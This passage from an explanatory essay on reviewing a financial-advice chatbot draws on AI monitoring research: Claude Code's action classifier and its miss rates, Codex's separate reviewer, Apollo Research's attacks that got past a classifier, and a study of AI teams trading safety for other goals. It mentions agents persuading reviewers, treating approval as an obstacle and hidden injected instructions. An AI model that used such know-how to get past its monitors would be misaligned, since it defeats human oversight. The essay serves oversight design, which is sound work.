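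However, the critic should probably not see the writer's arguments. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that approves or blocks the actions of Claude Code, a programming agent. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. Anthropic withheld the explanations so that the agent could not talk the classifier into an approval, and the tool results to keep out hostile instructions hidden in files or web pages. Adding the explanations and tool results made the classifier worse at catching actions the user had not authorised.

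A critic of financial advice can't go that far, because it needs the product facts. Marlow could give its critic the client survey but withhold the marketing department's memo on why the survey is sound.

### Independence without a salary

Firms usually separate reviewers from sales because commissions could bias their decisions. A critic earns no commission, but there is a similar reason to keep it separate. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes a separate reviewer for Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Training the main agent to finish tasks creates pressure to treat approval as another obstacle, so OpenAI gives the decision to a second agent with no task to finish.

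Assigning writing and review to separate roles doesn't guarantee that the writer and reviewer will make different errors. In OpenAI's 2025 code review system, both were the same underlying model. When Trębacz and colleagues reduced the computation available to the reviewer, the share of known faults it found fell faster for model-written code than for human-written code. In daily use, authors changed their code after 46 percent of the reviewer's comments on fully model-written changes and 53 percent of those on human-written ones. The researchers considered the reviewer similarly effective on both, but these figures are based only on comments the reviewer made, so they don't capture faults that the writer and reviewer both overlooked.

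Microsoft's Researcher tool uses models from two developers. GPT drafts a report and Claude reviews it for accuracy, completeness and sound citations, according to Microsoft's *Critique in Researcher* (2026). *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher*, a Microsoft blog post by gauravanand (2026), reports a score 7.0 points above the best earlier system on a benchmark of 100 research tasks. This compares two different products, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the critic or from using another company's model. A company can find this out for its own chatbot by running tests with planted faults.

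### A named person, and an experiment with AI teams

One recent experiment bears on whether putting somebody in charge helps. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single AI agents with teams of nine agents running on the same model. In each team, a manager divided the work among eight programmers. The experiment covered five Anthropic models, typically with about 30 runs for each model and arrangement.

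In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The program had to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, so catching 27 of the 28 cases among the 100 test patients would have cost at least $1,445 per patient. The agents could not meet both goals and had to choose which one to miss. The safety score was the share of sepsis cases that the finished program caught. In a second task, the agents built a news recommender and had to balance increasing views against limiting misinformation.

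Teams usually scored lower on safety than single agents. On the sepsis task, the team's score was about 59 points lower with Mythos Preview, the most capable model, about 35 points lower with Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and at most 5 points lower with the other two models. On the news task, the gap was smallest with Mythos Preview, at 3 points, and between 12 and 17 points with the others. A developer could not have predicted a team's behaviour from tests of the single agent.

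The researchers then tried ways to close the gap. In some teams, programmers reviewed one another's work. In others, each programmer had a dedicated reviewer, or the manager reviewed everything. None of these arrangements reliably restored the single agent's behaviour, even when reviewers were told to focus on safety. On the sepsis task, making every programmer personally responsible for safety, or requiring them to escalate concerns to the manager, didn't reliably help either. The table gives the average gain in safety score, in percentage points, from other changes.

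| Change from the ordinary team | Sepsis task | News task |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 (not significant) | 4.3 |
| One programmer named as safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 (not significant) |
| Manager publishes a safety specification | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Safety lead and specification | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| Single agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 12.4 |

The safety lead was responsible for the finished program and could change any file to fix it. Having a safety lead worked well on the sepsis task but barely worked on the news task. The specification helped somewhat on both tasks, and using the two together was the most reliable.

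To find out why, the researchers had another model read the transcripts. Agents in ordinary teams were less likely to test the whole program, to notice that it harmed patients, or to fix the harm once they noticed it. Accounting for these behaviours reduced the sepsis gap from 24 points to 4, but reduced the gap on the news task only from 12.4 points to 10.4. The researchers assigned the team structures at random but only observed the behaviours, so this explanation is less certain than the effect of the structures. The specification hardly changed how often agents tested or noticed harm, and seems to have worked by making them more cautious.

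In a third set of tests, agents wrote consulting proposals, some for ethically doubtful work such as evading sanctions. With Opus 4.1, an ethics lead outside the normal chain of delegation raised the team's ethics score above the single agent's.

The study covers only Claude models and measured how they chose between competing goals, so it doesn't show how often review catches misleading statements. It does support giving one agent authority over the whole result, in addition to having agents criticise one another's parts. The lead agent was a model, so the study provides little evidence about whether a human signature helps.

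A named person has to be accountable for the system instead of each message. FINRA suggests in its July notice that a firm may consider the qualifications of whoever supervises, validates or reviews an AI tool. The named person should also be able to change the prompt, make the critic stricter and take the chatbot out of service.

### Risk tiers in live use

Developers already sort outputs and actions by risk, mostly to save computation and interruptions. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative count for 10,000 actions by Codex. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside a restricted environment and needed no approval. A reviewing agent approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Without the reviewing agent, a person would have had to review all 720.

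The reviewer denied 90.3 percent of test actions that went beyond what the user wanted, such as irreversible deletions. But it does not check what happens inside the restricted environment. If a harmful action falls into the exempt tier, the reviewer cannot catch it, just as pre-publication compliance review cannot catch a mass mailing that a branch office mislabels as correspondence.

Anthropic's classifier for Claude Code adds a second stage. Fixed rules first let through actions such as reading files. A fast filter, instructed to err towards blocking, then gives a yes or no on the rest. Only the actions it flags go to a slower check with written reasoning.

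| Claude Code classifier | Harmless actions blocked | Unauthorised actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second column comes from 10,000 real actions. The third comes from only 52, so the true miss rate for both stages could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. For example, it might treat a request to clean up some code as permission to overwrite the project's history. A critic of financial advice faces a similar problem when judging whether a reply's mention of a risk is enough.

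If these rates held for a million replies, of which 2,000 were violations, the fast filter alone would flag about 86,700, and both stages together would flag about 5,650. Adding the second stage would save people from reading about 81,000 replies but let about 208 more violations through.

Staging also reduces the computing power that screening needs. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a system that screens for requests for help with weapons. A lightweight probe of the model's internal activity checks every exchange, and a stronger classifier examines those it flags. The system adds about 1 percent to the computing power used, compared with 23.7 percent for its predecessor, and refused 0.05 percent of harmless queries during a month of use. OpenAI also runs small classifiers first in areas such as biology and self-harm, then a reasoning model that applies the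 detailed policy. In some launches, the reasoning model took up to 16 percent of all computing power.

A first stage that uses little compute can recognise a conversation about biology more easily than a misleading omission. A financial chatbot's first stage could therefore select replies by subject, such as those that mention returns, income or safety, and leave the judgement to a critic that has the source documents. The first stage should also check the customer's question, because a reply about moving a maturing CD may contain none of those words even though it leaves out deposit insurance.

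OpenAI's account of the safeguards on GPT-5.6 describes automated systems that look across conversations for unsafe patterns that a critic reviewing one message at a time can't detect. World Investments lacked such a check on its annuity exchanges.

### From templates to versions

The accountable person approves a particular model, its prompt, the documents it can use and the critic's settings as one package, which is the chatbot equivalent of a filed fact-sheet template. Routine changes, such as adding a new month's returns, can then be made without fresh approval, but a new model or a new instruction about how to describe risk would need it.

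Anthropic's prompt for its classifier has a fixed template, which defines how the classifier interprets actions and the user's wishes, and three slots that each user may change: which places to trust, what to block and which exceptions to allow. A brokerage firm could let product staff fill in the slots but let only the accountable person change the template.

Exceptions need watching because people tend to add them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June nearly half of active command-line users had written standing permissions for shell commands, many broad enough to allow almost anything. Auto mode suspends the broadest of these permissions. A firm could give each exception an expiry date, so that someone has to justify it again to keep it.

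OpenAI often starts a new model with stricter policies and more checking, then relaxes both as it learns how people use the model. FINRA's advance filing requirement for new firms follows the same logic. A brokerage firm could likewise have people read a larger share of replies in the weeks after each major change.

### Checks of what has passed

Random checks carry over unchanged in principle, and AI developers can check much larger samples than brokerage firms can. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports that OpenAI samples roughly 200,000 or more conversations per model to estimate how often its models fail in real use. Another model grades the conversations in 19 categories, including made-up facts and concealed uncertainty. People should still review some of the replies it passes.

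The second reading is harder to transfer. An advertisement is public, so a firm can send it to FINRA, but customers' conversations are private, and outside evaluators generally can't see them. As a substitute, Sheahan and Carroll took about 100,000 conversations that users had agreed to make public in 2023 and 2024, had five newer OpenAI models write a new last reply to each, and compared the failure rates with those in real use. The estimates were typically off by a factor of about three, and by much more for failures linked to tool use. An outsider could use this method to tell a common fault from a rare one, but could hardly use it to confirm that a company meets a limit of one violation in a thousand.

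Outsiders can also test the screening directly. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, devised attacks that got past Anthropic's classifier and showed some of them to Anthropic, which then strengthened the classifier. On a second set that Anthropic never saw, the classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2 percent of those it had previously caught. Across both sets, its miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent, Anthropic reports. A hidden test set checks whether a fix also works on new cases. FINRA's letters include no such check, so a firm can correct the sentence FINRA objected to without showing that it would avoid the same fault in its next advertisement.

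Record-keeping becomes easier because software can log the versions, documents, scores and human decisions behind each reply. It can also keep rejected drafts, which brokerage firms don't have to log. The log will contain customers' financial details, so the firm has to limit who can read it.

### Sanctions

The threat of suspension gives a salesperson a reason to be careful, but it can't deter a model, which has no licence or income to lose. Developers can change the model's behaviour through training, which risks teaching it to pass the critic, or they can limit what it does. When Anthropic's classifier blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the program stops and asks a person. This limit works even if the model has learned nothing from the earlier blocks.

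Withdrawing a faulty model version is more effective than suspending a salesperson because it ends that version's errors in every conversation at once. Fines and suspensions still give the firm and its managers a reason to withdraw it.

### What people add at the end

In 2026 Anthropic had a research vendor study 1,053 paid testers using Claude Code in a practice environment. The testers knew they were in an evaluation but not what it measured. At one point in each session, the vendor replaced an ordinary permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. Testers caught about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

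The classifier also blocked nearly all the commands that testers refused. It blocked 800 that testers approved, while testers refused only six that it allowed. Together they would have stopped 943 commands, less than one percentage point better than the classifier alone. Testers refused 15 percent of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5 percent of those it allowed, so they mostly caught the easier cases.

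Anthropic sells the classifier, and the testers had no projects of their own at risk. A compliance reader also knows that the software has already flagged the message, and so should do better than these testers, though Great Point's supervisors did not.

### A pipeline for a million replies

Suppose Marlow's chatbot writes 1,000,000 replies in a month and 2,000 of them violate the standard. A critic catches 80 percent of the violations and wrongly flags 1 percent of the acceptable replies. People then read every flagged reply. Among these, they wrongly clear 30 percent of the violations and wrongly block 5 percent of the acceptable replies. These rates are invented.

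| | Violations | Acceptable replies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by the chatbot | 2,000 | 998,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Flagged by the critic | 1,600 | 9,980 | 11,580 |
| Blocked by the readers | 1,120 | 499 | 1,619 |
| Sent to customers | 880 | 997,501 | 998,381 |

Only 13.8 percent of the flags are true violations, which is rare enough that people searching for them do badly. The critic flags 80 percent of violations and the readers catch 70 percent of those, so the overall catch rate is 56 percent. Of the 880 violations that get through, the critic misses 400 and the readers clear 480. At three minutes each, the readings take 579 hours, about a month's work for five people reading six hours a day.

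In this design, the readers can lower the catch rate but not raise it, because they never see the replies that the critic passed. If the program blocked every flagged reply, the catch rate would be 80 percent. Of the flagged replies, the readers release 9,481 good ones and 480 bad ones, or about 20 good replies for each bad one.

Whether that is a good bargain depends on the costs. Trębacz and colleagues write the value of showing a person a flag as

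*P*(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − *P*(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

If three minutes of reading cost Marlow $3 and each needless delay costs $1, a flag is worth reading when a stopped violation saves more than about $28. Since the readers release 30 percent of the violations anyway, the threshold rises to about $40. Many misleading answers about retirement savings would do far more damage than that. For its code reviewers, by contrast, OpenAI accepted a lower catch rate to avoid false alarms, because programmers stop using a reviewer that wastes their time.

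### Changing the design

The next table compares other designs under the same assumptions. In the design with two critics, a flag from either critic sends the reply to a reader, and in the design with two readers, an objection from either reader blocks the reply.

| Design | Violations that escape | Hours of reading | Good answers blocked or spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| One critic, one reader | 880 | 579 | 499 |
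| One critic, no readers | 400 | 0 | 9,980 |
| Two critics with identical errors | 880 | 579 | 499 |
| Two critics with independent errors | 656 | 1,089 | 993 |
| One critic, two independent readers | 544 | 1,158 | 973 |
| Automatic revision of low-risk flags | 768 | 174 | 499 |

A real pair of critics misses between 4 percent of violations (0.2 × 0.2), the rate if their errors are independent, and 20 percent, the rate if their errors are identical. Even with independent errors, escapes drop only from 880 to 656, because the readers clear 30 percent of the extra violations the second critic flags. False alarms and the amount of reading both nearly double.

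A second reader stops more violations for about the same work, but only if the two decide independently, so Marlow would have to hide the first reader's verdict from the second. Improving the existing readers would require no extra reading. If they wrongly cleared 15 percent of violations instead of 30, only 640 would get through.

For automatic revision, suppose that 70 percent of flags are low-risk, such as a missing expense ratio, and that the share is the same for true and false flags. A program rewrites those replies, correcting 80 percent of the violations and spoiling 5 percent of the good answers. People read only the other 30 percent, so human reading falls by 70 percent. Somewhat fewer violations escape than in the original design, because the program is assumed to correct a larger share of violations than people catch. If it corrected only half of the violations, 1,104 would escape.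 The critic should therefore check each revised reply, and the company should plant faults in this branch as well.

### Measuring the pipeline with planted violations

Marlow doesn't know any of the rates in this example and would have to measure them. It could add 200 known violations to the month's replies, in conversations with no real customer. At the assumed rates, the critic would flag about 160 and the readers would clear about 48 of those, leaving 112 stopped, for an estimated catch rate of 56 percent (95 percent range, roughly 49 to 63 percent). The test would add about eight hours of reading and would show how many violations each stage misses.

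Random samples are much less efficient at the critic's stage. Only 0.04 percent of the unflagged replies are violations, so Marlow would need to read about 7,400 of them, which would take 370 hours, for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one. But almost 5 percent of the flagged replies that readers have cleared are violations, so a second person who reread 200 of those would come across about ten in ten hours. The unflagged sample is still worth reading when the budget allows, because planted faults include only the kinds that somebody thought of.

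### Delay and blocked answers

Most customers notice only the second or two that the critic needs. The 1.2 percent whose replies it flags wait for a person. If one reader is always on duty through a 30-day month of 720 hours, 579 hours of reading keep that reader busy 80 percent of the time. When replies arrive at random and reading times vary widely, the average delay is approximately

*t* / (1 − *b*),

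where *t* is the average reading time and *b* the share of time the reader is busy. Here that is 3 / 0.2, or about 15 minutes, and longer at busy hours. Two readers on duty would cut it to under four minutes for twice the wages. So would automatic revision, more or less, since a single reader would then be busy only a quarter of the time. Two independent critics would produce more flags than one reader could ever get through.

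If the critic's false alarm rate rose from 1 to 2 percent, flags would increase to 21,560 and reading time to 1,078 hours, without stopping any more violations. The burden would also fall unevenly. A critic that reacts to the word "safe" would mostly delay cautious customers who ask whether an investment is safe, and who would benefit most from a good answer.

OpenAI avoids some of the delay by running its reasoning model after the reply is sent, and it can still intervene. Marlow could do the same for low-risk questions and send a correction when a reply fails the check. But if a customer asks whether to move a maturing CD into the Alder Ridge fund, Marlow should check the answer before sending it, because a correction that arrives after the transfer may be too late.
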